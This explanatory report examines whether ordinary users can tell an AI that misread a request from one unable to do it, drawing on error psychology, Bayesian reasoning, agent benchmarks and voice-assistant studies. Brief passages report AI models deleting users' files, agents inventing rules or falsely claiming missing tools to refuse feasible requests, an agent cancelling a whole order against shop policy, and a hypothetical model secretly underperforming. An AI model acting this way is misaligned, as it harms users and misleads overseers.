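# Can non-experts tell whether an AI misunderstood them or could not do the task?

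## What it means for an AI to misread a request or to be unable to do it

People with no training in AI or robotics now give instructions to voice assistants, chatbots, robots and software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as making a purchase). When an instruction fails, the person who gave it usually forms a view of why. Psychologists call a judgment about the cause of an event an attribution. Often the person has to decide whether the AI took the request to mean something else or understood it but lacked the ability to carry it out. How well non-experts tell these causes apart has some practical importance, because the two call for different responses and because developers might want to train models on what people tell them went wrong.

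### One request, three failures

Suppose a woman in New York types to an AI assistant, "Book me a flight to Portland on Friday morning." She means Portland, Oregon, but there is also a Portland in Maine.

In one version, she had said ten minutes earlier in the same conversation that she would spend Friday at her firm's Oregon office, but the assistant bought a ticket to Maine. The assistant had enough information to work out what she meant and could have bought the Oregon ticket just as easily, so it misread her request. She should cancel the ticket and restate the destination. Because better booking tools would not help her, the developer should look at how the model uses earlier messages, and perhaps have it read the destination back before it spends money.

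Now suppose the assistant picks the right Oregon flight and fills in her name, but can't go further because the airline blocks automated buyers. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travelers (CBS News, 2026, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). This is an inability because the assistant has the right goal but no permitted way to reach it. Rewording the request would not help, so she would do better to take the flight number and buy the ticket herself. The developer needs an agreement with the airline or, failing that, a model that tells her about the obstacle at the start.

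Finally, suppose she never mentioned Oregon, and the assistant buys a ticket to Portland, Maine. Her request was underspecified, because the assistant had no information that settled which Portland she meant. She could fix this by adding the state, and the developer could fix it by building a model that asks. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether language models can detect a user's hidden goal by asking questions. It notes that they often answer immediately instead, although asking substantially improved their performance in some domains.

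The misreading and the underspecified request both result in the same ticket to Maine. Someone who saw only the ticket could not tell which had happened, because the two cases differ in what was said earlier in the conversation.

Developers already distinguish misunderstood requests from other failures. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures from records of their actions, has separate categories for an intent that was misunderstood, one that was under-specified and one that the available tools cannot serve. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, separates "misaligned goals" from "execution errors". Its example of misaligned goals is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", though the category also includes following malicious instructions hidden in a website, which is not misreading.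 In an execution error, the assistant understands the task but does it wrongly, for instance by giving an incorrect medication dosage. The document prescribes reasoning about the user's intent and asking clarifying questions to address misaligned goals, and limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty to address execution errors. It also tells the assistant to be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

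### Defining the causes

A misreading is a failure in which the AI pursues something other than what the user wanted, though it could have done what they wanted. An inability is a failure in which the AI has the right goal but lacks the skill, tool or physical means to reach it. If a user wants a trip to Oregon and the assistant tries to book Maine, but could not have booked Oregon either, the failure fits neither definition. The assistant has both faults, and fixing one would only reveal the other.

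Both definitions depend on the word "could", so applying them requires a way to check what an AI could do. Chen and colleagues (2021) offered one in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. In an appendix, they ask whether Codex is "intent aligned", meaning that it intends to do what the user wants. Because it is unclear in what sense a language model intends anything, they replaced this informal definition with conditions that an experiment can test. A model is misaligned with the user's intent if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and if it can both output A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

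Under this test, a model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on far less data than its original training used, or by using another technique that draws out an existing ability. It also counts if it can do a second task that is known to require the first. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable. In the flight case, a tester might ask for "Portland, Oregon" and see whether the right ticket arrives, then show the model the original conversation and ask which Portland the woman meant. If the model succeeded at both, it could have booked the ticket she wanted and could have worked out which Portland she meant.

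Chen and colleagues applied the test to buggy code. They put three worked examples before each of 158 programming problems. The examples were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, it evidently had the skill to write better code. They think Codex continues whatever text it receives with more of the same, whether or not that helps the user.

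The weakest part of the argument is the second condition, that Codex could tell when a user wanted bug-free code. The Codex researchers assumed, without showing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the model had performed worse because the input was unfamiliar. In that case it could not have written good code after such a prompt, and the failure would be closer to inability. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code in its training data is full of similar bugs. They acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of misalignment has "various problems and subtleties". The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a model that does not meet them may still be misaligned.

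The Codex test is also narrower than misreading. Imagine an assistant that can book any flight but is too weak at following long conversations to connect "the Oregon office" with "Portland". It pursued the wrong task and could have done the right one, so it misread the user. But it could not have told what she wanted, so the Codex test does not cover this case. The definitions above count it as misreading because the user still has to say what she wants more plainly, though in ordinary speech people also call it an inability to understand.

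### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Research on human error offers another way to classify failures, though psychologists developed it for people, not machines. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by whether the person's actions went as intended. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan, and a lapse is forgetting part of the plan. If the actions went as intended but missed the goal, the plan was wrong, and Reason calls the error a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, and a junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease calls for an adjusted dose has made a mistake.

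Reason's terms do not map neatly onto misreading and inability. The people Reason describes mostly pursue their own goals, whereas an assistant takes its goal from someone else and so can also get the goal wrong. The assistant that bought the ticket to Maine on purpose executed its plan perfectly. Its error is closest to what Reason calls a mistake, but the junior doctor's error, which comes from missing knowledge, is also a mistake. Slips are hard to classify too. An assistant that selects Oregon correctly nineteen times and hits the wrong line of the menu on the twentieth has the right goal and, in most senses, the skill, but it lacks reliability. Studies tend to classify such errors as failures of execution, alongside inability, although a slip is not quite the same as inability.

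The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's model, running with full access and without protective isolation, wiped users' home directories "in a handful" of cases. To a user who has lost their files, this looks like the assistant in the *Model Spec* that took "clean up my desktop" too far. But OpenAI said the model was trying to overwrite a variable that pointed to a temporary directory and deleted the home directory by accident, which looks like a slip in Reason's terms. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's own documentation describes the model taking destructive alternatives instead of asking the user, which makes the classification less clear.

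Reason also warns against inferring the cause of an error from the damage it did. He observes that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a fatal error must have been a huge blunder, when it was often a common slip.

### How people explain behaviour

People had long practice judging one another before they began judging machines. The psychologist Fritz Heider founded the study of how people explain everyday behavior with *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). He distinguished causes inside a person from causes in the situation, and divided the inner causes into whether someone can do a thing and whether they are trying to do it. This second distinction is similar to the one between inability and misreading, but not identical, since an assistant that misreads a request may be trying hard to do the wrong thing.

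Bernard Weiner, an American psychologist, later studied how people explain success and failure, especially at school, and how those explanations affect them. A student who blames a failed exam on low ability expects to fail the next one, while a student who blames a lack of effort can expect to do better by working harder. Users may likewise stop asking an AI assistant to book flights if they conclude that it can't, but rephrase the request if they conclude that it misunderstood. If they are wrong that it can't, they may never find out, because they have stopped trying.

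### Why behaviour alone does not settle the cause

If the ticket to Maine is the only evidence, it is consistent with any goal the assistant might have had, given some combination of skill and error. An assistant that meant to book Maine and books competently would buy this ticket. So would one that meant to book Oregon but clicked the wrong line, and one that had no view about which Portland to book and always buys the first flight on the list.

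Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of the point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people act and infers what they value. They model a person with a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how well or badly the person pursues it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy *π*, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The observer sees *π* but not *p* or *R*, and looks for a pair such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the equation true. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs *π*.

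Watching for longer is no help, since the theorem already grants the observer perfect knowledge of the policy. The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person wants precisely whatever they happen to do and is flawless at getting it. Worse, one can reverse both the goal and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and is perverse in pursuing it, and the behaviour stays the same at almost no cost in simplicity. (These results assume a "reasonable" programming language. That the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is something they argue for informally and label a conjecture.)

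People routinely judge what others are trying to do and where they have made mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

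Their paper concerns human preferences, so it applies only by analogy to people who judge machines, and the analogy is imperfect. Judging a machine can be easier because there is more evidence than its behaviour. The user of an assistant knows what she asked for and roughly what the product is for, and a developer can rerun the system under altered conditions, which is how many studies establish the true cause. It can also be harder because the shared assumptions come from dealing with humans. A person who talks fluently about fares and connections can nearly always buy a ticket. That may not hold for a given machine, and an observer who assumes it does may go wrong without noticing.

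### What a cue is worth

Once some assumptions are in place, observation can shift the odds. A cue is anything a person can observe that makes one cause more likely than another, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Write *M* for misreading, *I* for inability and *c* for the cue. Then

P(*M* | *c*) = P(*c* | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(*c* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*c* | *I*) P(*I*)].

P(*M*) and P(*I*) are the priors, the probabilities before anyone looks at the cue. In this example, both are 0.5, and the numbers for three things a user might see are invented.

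| What the user sees | Probability under misreading | Probability under inability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent completion of the wrong task | 0.8 | 0.1 | Misreading 89% |
| A stall | 0.1 | 0.5 | Inability 83% |
| A generic error message | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% each |

The first result is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), and the second is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1). Each result depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. The error message is equally likely under both causes, so it doesn't help the user tell them apart. The columns need not add up to 1, because an error message can accompany either of the other two.

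The probability of each cause also depends on what the person believed beforehand. If the woman already knows that her airline blocks AI agents, she might start at 80% for inability. A stall then raises this to 95%, while the generic error message leaves it at 80%. The result also depends on which causes are considered. If an underspecified request is a third possible cause, with equal priors for all three, and it also produces fluent completion of the wrong task with probability 0.8, the probability of misreading drops from 89% to 47%, which a questionnaire with only two answers would not show.

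Real probabilities are hard to find, and some evidence suggests that the numbers above overstate how reliable the cues are. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sampled repeated answers from Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted a question as solvable if the model got it right more than half the time. The model answered questions it could not solve in 20% of all cases and declined questions it could solve in 3.4%. So a model can respond fluently even when it cannot do the task. Answering a question wrongly differs from completing the wrong task, but a user who cannot check the work may well confuse the two. If the probability of such fluent output under inability is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the 89% above falls to 62%.

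A refusal can also mislead users about why an AI failed. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes two examples in its list of agent errors. In one, an agent wrongly believes that it lacks a tool and abandons part of the job. In the other, it infers a rule that does not exist and rejects a feasible request. In the first case, the agent may have understood the user perfectly and had the means to help, so a user who believes its claim that it can't do the task will wrongly conclude that inability was the cause.

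## How studies establish the true cause and score people's answers

To judge whether someone explained a failure correctly, researchers have to know what caused it. They can't rely on the AI's own explanation, because agents sometimes wrongly report that they lack a tool. Instead, researchers plant a failure whose cause they know, read the system's logs, rerun the task with one thing changed, or have experts label the record of what the agent did. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same failure, partly because studies define the causes differently.

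### Planting a known failure

The most direct way to know why an AI failed is to create the cause deliberately. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) did this for underspecified requests in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They built 300 programming and database tasks by having annotators take tasks with complete instructions and remove or obscure three to five pieces of information in each. One database question asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous wording and 22% are contradictions. The agent can question a simulated human, who supplies a missing piece only if the agent asks about it specifically.

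Removing information from a task does not guarantee that the gap causes the failure, because the agent might guess correctly or fail for some other reason. Trinh and colleagues therefore kept a task only if models that had no way to ask questions solved it at most 5% of the time, and at least one model with all the information solved it close to 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, it solved only 69.1% with full information, so some of its failures there probably had another cause besides missing information.

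Many of the gaps are hard to see from the request alone. Opus found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A person who sees only the request is likely to miss many of them too.

When researchers plant the cause of a failure, they decide which causes occur and how often, so the results can't show how common each cause is in daily use. Misreadings are also harder to plant than gaps in ability, because researchers have to get a capable system to pursue the wrong goal. They can script the whole failure instead, but then participants see only the cues the researchers thought to include.

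A study that plants faults also needs cases without them, because otherwise a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an automated judge by planting 472 faults in agents' work on *EverydayBench*, a set of 77 everyday tasks such as choosing products and planning trips. The judge caught 90.7% of the faults, but it also flagged 11.7% of the 120 claims the researchers had left unchanged.

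### Reading the logs

A log is a system's record of its run, including its messages, the tools it called and what they returned. If a website refused access or a connection timed out, the log usually shows it, while the user may have to guess.

Logs can also separate failures that look the same in the output. In one *EverydayBench* task, a user asked for official US wage figures for three AI-related jobs. The figure for software developers also covers quality-assurance analysts and testers, but the table that GPT-6.1 Sol delivered did not mention this. The log shows that the model had found this information but did not pass it on. A model that never looked could have delivered the same table. Across four high-scoring set-ups, the missing point appeared somewhere in the model's own messages, searches or files in 55% of such omissions. An AI judge searched the logs for the missing points, and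 a stricter second reading changed 81 of the 313 verdicts that it re-examined.

Long logs are much harder to use. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs with a median record of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They argue that AI judges tend to settle on a plausible cause before reading enough. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it had not yet examined, its score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Telling it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479. On much shorter records from *AgentRx*, the instruction to keep searching lowered its score slightly, from 0.414 to 0.379, probably because there was little left to find and the prompting only pushed it to change its answer.

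Logs omit some of the evidence. Raj and colleagues point out that many commercial models do not expose their reasoning, so an error may begin in a hidden step. This especially affects misreadings, because the agent may interpret the request in such a step. Logs also don't record what the user wanted, which may differ from what she typed.

### Changing one thing and running the task again

If a request fails and then succeeds after a single change, that change is a clue to the cause. Trinh and colleagues changed the information available. A researcher can also change the wording while keeping the goal fixed.

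For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 smartphone requests from 28 older adults in China, who often described a problem instead of giving a command ("The sound is too low, I cannot hear it"). They rewrote 100 of these as short, explicit instructions with the same goal. AutoGLM, an agent that operates a phone, completed 37 of these tasks with the original requests and 61 with the rewritten ones. The model Qwen3-VL-Flash went from 23 to 46. The phone and the tasks were the same, so the agents evidently could do many of the tasks they had failed.

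Rewriting also helped with the 18 of the 100 requests that were already clear and explicit, which counts against the idea that the agents had misread the original requests. On these 18, successes rose from 5 to 9 for AutoGLM and from 3 to 7 for Qwen. Both gains are 22 percentage points, almost the same as the overall gains of 24 and 23. With 18 tasks, this could be luck. If it isn't, rewriting does something besides removing ambiguity, perhaps by bringing requests closer to the style on which the agents were trained.

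Another 38 of the requests left out details that the task required. A rewriter who adds such a detail changes the request's content as well as its wording, so if the AI then succeeds, the first failure could have come from a misreading or from the missing detail. A second failure does not prove inability either, because some other wording might have worked.

Reruns also have practical limits. Researchers can't unsend an email to see what the agent would have done otherwise, and the web changes between attempts. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same finished *EverydayBench* outputs after 30 days, the average score fell from 68.98% to 61.42% because the cited pages had changed.

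### Having experts label the record

For *AgentRx*, three annotators read failed runs step by step and noted every failure. They picked the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered and assigned it to one of nine categories. Each run took 20 minutes or more on average, and all 170 runs took 62.5 hours.

In one run, a simulated customer of an online shop wanted to cancel only the garden hose in a pending order. The shop does not let customers cancel part of an order. The assistant treated partial cancellation as allowed, called the cancellation tool and cancelled the whole order.

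The annotators labelled this "intent-plan misalignment". Under the checklist, that category applies when the agent pursued a different goal or violated a key constraint because it misunderstood, not because of missing information or a tool error. The label fits because the assistant had misunderstood a rule, and neither missing information nor a tool error was to blame. "Under-specified user intent" does not fit, because it requires a specific missing piece of information and the customer had named the hose. But a third category, "intent not supported", covers requests that no available tool can perform, and the shop seems to have given the assistant no way to cancel only the hose.

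By the earlier definitions, this failure is closer to an inability than to a misreading, because the assistant correctly identified what the customer wanted to cancel but had no permitted way to do it. It then made things worse with what Reason would call a mistake. In a similar run, the assistant tried to cancel part of an order with the tool for modifying orders, which requires a replacement item. The annotators labelled that run "invalid invocation" because the tool call was incomplete. Neither run's label shows that the customer wanted something the shop doesn't offer.

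Other runs are easier to label. When a customer asked for a black lamp and the shop had several, the annotators chose "under-specified user intent". When a web-browsing agent had to take a snapshot from a YouTube video but had no way to do it, they chose "intent not supported".

Part of the trouble is that *AgentRx* describes intent-plan misalignment in one place as misinterpreting the user's goal or constraints, and in another as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent. The garden hose example fits the second description well, while an assistant that buys a ticket to the wrong Portland fits only the first.

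Three of the annotators nevertheless agreed closely when they labelled the same 30 runs, with a mean kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But this figure covers all nine categories, and the category closest to misreading, intent-plan misalignment, is rare. Only about 8% of runs in the three sets from which the 30 came have that label, so a typical sample would include two or three, which is too few to show how well annotators agree on it. The annotators also worked from shared guidelines, so their agreement shows that trained people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that the scheme draws the line in the right place.

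Using a model to label the causes is risky. On the retail runs, a GPT-5 judge never correctly identified an under-specified request, although the annotators had given a third of those runs that label. It was right about intent-plan misalignment 5.6% of the time with the checklist alone, and 61.1% of the time when it also had a list of the rules the agent had broken.

### Where other experts draw the line

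Zhan and colleagues examined the 63 tasks that AutoGLM failed in live apps and put 36 of them (57%) into a single category for intent and capability-boundary errors. The category includes both misreadings, such as taking a complaint about low volume for a question, and errors that look more like inability, such as attempting operations that need system permissions. Grouping them makes some sense, since an agent that keeps looking for a function that does not exist has also failed to understand its situation. But the total doesn't show how many requests the agent misread, so the category can't serve as an answer key for testing whether people can tell the two apart. Zhan and colleagues also give no agreement figure for these labels.

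*EverydayBench* does separate failures of intent from other failures, but in a narrower sense. Huang and colleagues sort lost points into intent recognition, research (finding the information) and delivery (writing it up properly). A response loses points for intent recognition when it meets the explicit request but misses an unstated need. One user wanted a quick market check before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allow such rentals. The model did what the user asked, so "misreading" is not quite the right word for this error.

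Huang and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to assign each lost point to one of eleven types within these categories. It matched the human label in 92 of 100 cases, but they seem to have derived the types from the same 100 cases, which may inflate the figure. They also found that the model used "other" as a catch-all. When they revised its instructions and had it relabel 376 such cases, with the agents' work unchanged, 111 moved to intent recognition and made up about a sixth of that category's final total.

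### Two causes, bad luck and holding back

*AgentRx* assigns each run a single cause, the earliest unrecovered failure, even when there are several causes. In the black lamp run, it labeled the lamp error as the cause, although the assistant also modified the order too soon, which locked the order and kept the customer from exchanging a backpack. In a longer run with 22 marked failures, a browsing agent could not find arrival times for the requested date, and the agent directing it then tried repeatedly to get them by email. The annotators judged that the emails did not fit the user's intent, but they named the failed search as the root cause. A user who saw only the emails might reasonably say that the agent had misunderstood, and a study with one correct answer per run would mark that answer wrong.

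A fairer study could accept any cause that was present as a correct answer. It could also repair one fault at a time and rerun the task. If the task succeeds only after both repairs, someone who named either fault was partly right.

Chance can also mislead researchers about why an agent failed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If an agent completes a task half the time however the user words it, then in a quarter of cases it will fail the original request and complete a reworded one. A researcher who ran each version only once would wrongly blame the wording in those cases. To avoid this, researchers have to run both versions many times and compare success rates.

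Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, test whether an error recurs when they give the agent new tasks that keep the suspected trigger. For example, if an agent analyzed a table but stopped without saving the report, they might ask it to query a database and save the result. They require at least three such tasks. If the error recurs in two thirds of them, they attribute it to the agent's general behaviour. If it never recurs, they attribute it to something specific to the original task.

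The test is lenient because an error counts as recurring in a task if it appears in any attempt, and the standard setting is three attempts. An error that occurs at random in 30% of attempts would appear at least once in three attempts 66% of the time. With three new tasks, it would count as general behaviour about 73% of the time. Such an agent is unreliable, which neither "misreading" nor "inability" describes well.

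A system may also understand a request and have the skill to do it, but hold back. For example, a model might do worse work on coding tasks whose purpose it objects to, without disclosing this. An observer who saw only the weak results would probably conclude that the model couldn't do better. A researcher could test whether it was holding back by giving it matched tasks with a different stated purpose and comparing the scores.

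### Ways of asking people

After establishing the true cause of each failure, researchers need answers they can compare with it. The question format affects what people can express.

Interviews let people describe a failure in their own words and mention causes the researcher had not considered. But they are slow, and the interviewer's wording can easily influence the answers. When Zhan and colleagues interviewed older adults to collect requests, they gave no sample phrasings, so that people would not copy them. Questions about causes need the same caution, since asking "Did it misunderstand you?" already suggests an answer.

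Written free-text answers are easier to collect but often ambiguous. "It didn't get the flight I wanted" could mean that the assistant failed to understand which flight or failed to obtain it. Someone has to sort such answers into categories, which adds the sorter's judgment to the participant's. Two people should sort them independently and report how often they agree.

Yes/no questions avoid the sorting. A study could ask "Did the assistant know which Portland you meant?" and, separately, "Could it have bought that ticket?" These questions need no technical vocabulary, and people can report two causes at once. But some people say yes to anything plausible, so the questions should include plausible causes that are false. In a similar check for *ProbeAgent*, human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that the system had assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions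 that did not apply. They therefore accepted one in six of the descriptions that did not apply, an error that the 90.0% figure does not measure.

Studies can also ask people to rank statements from most to least likely. This gives credit for a near miss, because someone who puts the true cause second knows more than someone who puts it last. However, a ranking does not show whether the top two were nearly tied, and a person who thinks every statement is wrong still has to put one first.

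Researchers who use a closed format must also decide whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Leaving it out makes guesses look like beliefs, but including it means that cautious people answer fewer questions than bold ones and that some people choose it to avoid thinking. *AgentRx* lets its automated judge label a failure "inconclusive" but instructs it to do so sparingly and to describe the failure when it does. Asking people who choose "don't know" what they would need to see to decide might also discourage them from using it to avoid thinking.

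### Scoring the answers

Suppose people explain 100 failures whose causes the researcher has established. The numbers below are invented.

| True cause | Named misreading | Named inability | Named underspecified request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 18 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Inability | 4 | 34 | 2 | 40 |
| Underspecified request | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 64 | 8 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true cause, how often people named each possible cause. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and the other cells show which causes people confused. People blamed inability for half of the misreadings, but they blamed misreading in only 4 of the 40 cases where the AI could not do the task.

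Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here (18 + 34 + 4) / 100 = 56%. Picking one of the three causes at random would give 33%. A person who always said "inability" would get 40% without looking at anything, so 40% is the better baseline. If ten people gave ten answers each, a statistical test has to account for the similarity between answers from the same person. Otherwise, the result will look more certain than it is.

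Precision and recall describe performance on a single cause. Precision is the share of the times people named a cause that they were right, and recall is the share of its true cases that they found. For misreading, precision is 18/28 = 64% and recall is 18/40 = 45%. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.53.

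The F1 for inability is 0.65, and for underspecified requests it is 0.29.

Trinh and colleagues use the same formula to score how well agents ask for help. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its F1 is only 14.5%. Two agents can also get similar F1 scores for opposite reasons. On the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 33.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29.9%. Codex had higher precision (56.5%, against 26.3% for Opus), but Opus had higher recall (34.6%, against 23.5%). F1 alone therefore doesn't show which way people err, but the whole confusion matrix does.

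Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected if people named causes at the same overall rates but without regard to the truth. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

In the table, *p*ₑ = 0.40 × 0.28 + 0.40 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.384, so κ = (0.56 − 0.384) / (1 − 0.384) = 0.29. A κ of zero would mean agreement no better than chance.

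The correction matters when studies contain different mixtures of causes. If the same people, with the same habits, judged 80 inabilities, 10 misreadings and 10 underspecified requests, their accuracy would rise to 74.5%, because they tend to answer "inability", which would now usually be correct. Kappa would be 0.28, almost unchanged.

A "don't know" option also makes accuracy ambiguous. If 20 of the 100 answers in the table became "don't know", and 6 of those had been correct guesses, people would be right in 50% of all cases but in 62.5% of the cases where they chose a cause. A study should report both figures, because a developer collecting explanations may be able to discard the "don't knows", whereas a user with a failed booking has to act even when unsure.

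Experts also disagree with each other. When two annotators rated 72 parts of agents' work for *EverydayBench*, their kappa was 0.642, and the automated judge's average kappa with them was 0.628. These ratings run from 1 to 5, so Huang and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Causes have no such order, so plain kappa suits them. If experts reach only about 0.64 with one another on the causes of failures, a non-expert who reaches 0.55 against one expert's labels is doing quite well.

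## How people explain the failures of voice assistants

Voice assistants offer some of the most direct evidence on how people explain AI failures, because researchers can use the logs to see which step failed and ask users what they thought had happened. Most of this evidence concerns older assistants, such as earlier versions of Alexa and Siri, which worked through a request in separate steps instead of passing it to a language model.

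### Where a spoken request can fail

Suppose a man says, "Alexa, move my dentist appointment to three on Friday." The assistant first has to detect that he is talking to it and turn the sound into text. It then matches the text to an intent, one of a fixed list of actions the developer has defined, such as "change an event". Next it fills in the details the action needs, in this case the event, day and time. Finally, it needs a function that can carry out the action.

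A voice assistant can fail to move a user's appointment in several ways. If it matches his words to "create an event", it has misread him, and he ends up with two appointments. If his words match no intent, the assistant takes no action. That is not quite a misreading, but the assistant has still failed to understand a request it could have carried out. If he left out the day, the request was underspecified. If the calendar can't move events, the assistant was unable to do the task.

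A user may well hear the same apology whether the assistant misunderstood him or could not do the task. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, collected six months of speech that had triggered such a reply from a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. They labelled 3,030 different utterances, of which 71% were background talk, television or accidental activations rather than requests. Of the 892 real requests, 731 (82%) were clear and asked for something the watch could do. Another 103 (12%) were clear but asked for something it could not do, and the rest were vague or asked for several things at once.

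So if a user made a real request and this watch apologized, the user would usually have been right to think that it could do the task but hadn't understood. A product with fewer functions would have a different mix of misunderstood requests and requests it couldn't carry out. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers worked from transcripts without the surrounding conversation, and they call their conclusions about what users intended educated guesses.

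### Whether people can place a misunderstanding

Goetsu and Sakai (2020), in *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures*, compared users' explanations with the logged causes. They built a calendar application for Alexa, in Japanese, that replied "Sorry, I cannot understand your request" whenever it could not process what someone said. In a pilot with ten students, they sorted the failures from the developer's side into seven types:

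- The request matched none of the stored sentence patterns.
- The application matched the request to the wrong intent.
- It found the right intent but could not extract a detail.
- It misheard part of the request.
- It misheard all of it.
- The user spoke when it was not listening.
- The user was not talking to it.

The students' explanations fell into only three groups: the application had misheard them, it did not accept their wording, or they had no idea why it had failed. Someone who suspects mishearing may repeat the request more slowly, while someone who suspects the wording may rephrase it.

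In the main study, 30 people each did three tasks, two of which Goetsu and Sakai had designed to go wrong in a particular way. In the last task, Alexa automatically converted "Christmas" into "December 25", so the application failed to recognise the request as a change of name. The researchers then interviewed each person for about ten minutes and drew that person's explanations from the interview.

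| Task | Failure it was designed to cause | Most common explanation | Mean frustration (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an event, giving the details one at a time | None | Misheard (48 of 104) | 2.73 |
| Create an event in a single sentence | No matching pattern | Wording not accepted (101 of 178) | 3.97 |
| Rename an event "Christmas" | Wrong intent | Reason unknown (136 of 199) | 4.40 |

The dialogues contained 586 failures, but participants described only 481 of them. They either missed the other 17.9% or did not think to mention them. They had no explanation for 42% of the failures they did describe.

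Participants noticed 150 pattern-match failures and diagnosed 72 of them (48.0%) correctly. They also blamed their wording for 77 failures that had other causes, so this explanation was right only about half the time. Some of those 77 diagnoses may be close to correct, because unusual wording can also stop an application from extracting a detail.

Participants did worse at explaining the 189 wrong intents they noticed. For 130 of these (68.8%), they could not say what had happened. The other 59 explanations were not really correct either, since none of the study's three categories of explanation meant "it took my request for a different one". The study therefore had no category for correctly identifying this failure, the one closest to a misunderstanding. The Christmas task probably makes people look worse at this than they are, because few users would guess that Alexa had turned a name into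 a date. A wrong intent with an obvious result, such as a second dentist appointment, might be easier to recognise.

Goetsu and Sakai conclude that users may tolerate mishearing better than rejected wording or an unexplained failure. Participants were significantly more frustrated in the second and third tasks than in the first, though the second and third did not differ significantly. But participants rated whole tasks, not single failures, and the more frustrating tasks also contained more failures, so participants may have been annoyed at failing more often rather than at the type of failure.

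All the participants were in their twenties with a science background, and 23 of the 30 had studied computer science, so they were not typical non-experts. Goetsu and Sakai suggest that some consumers might not know why any of the failures happened. The explanations also depend on how the researchers interpreted the interviews, and the paper gives no figure for how well two readers agreed.

A bigger limitation for this report is that none of the seven failure types involves a function the assistant lacks, so a participant who said "it can't do that" would always have been wrong. The study tests only whether people can locate a misunderstanding and can't show whether they can tell one from an inability.

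An earlier experiment that inspired this one did include missing functions, but did not separate them from phrasing the system could not parse. In *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, Myers, Furqan and colleagues (2018) watched 12 people use a voice calendar called DiscoverCal over three sessions. One of their four kinds of obstacle, "unfamiliar intent", covers both requests for functions the calendar lacked and unparseable requests for functions it had. Errors in language processing, where the calendar matched a request to the wrong intent, were the most common obstacle, but the others were more likely to frustrate or confuse people. Participants tended to get past obstacles by guessing instead of using the visual aids or recalling what they had learned.

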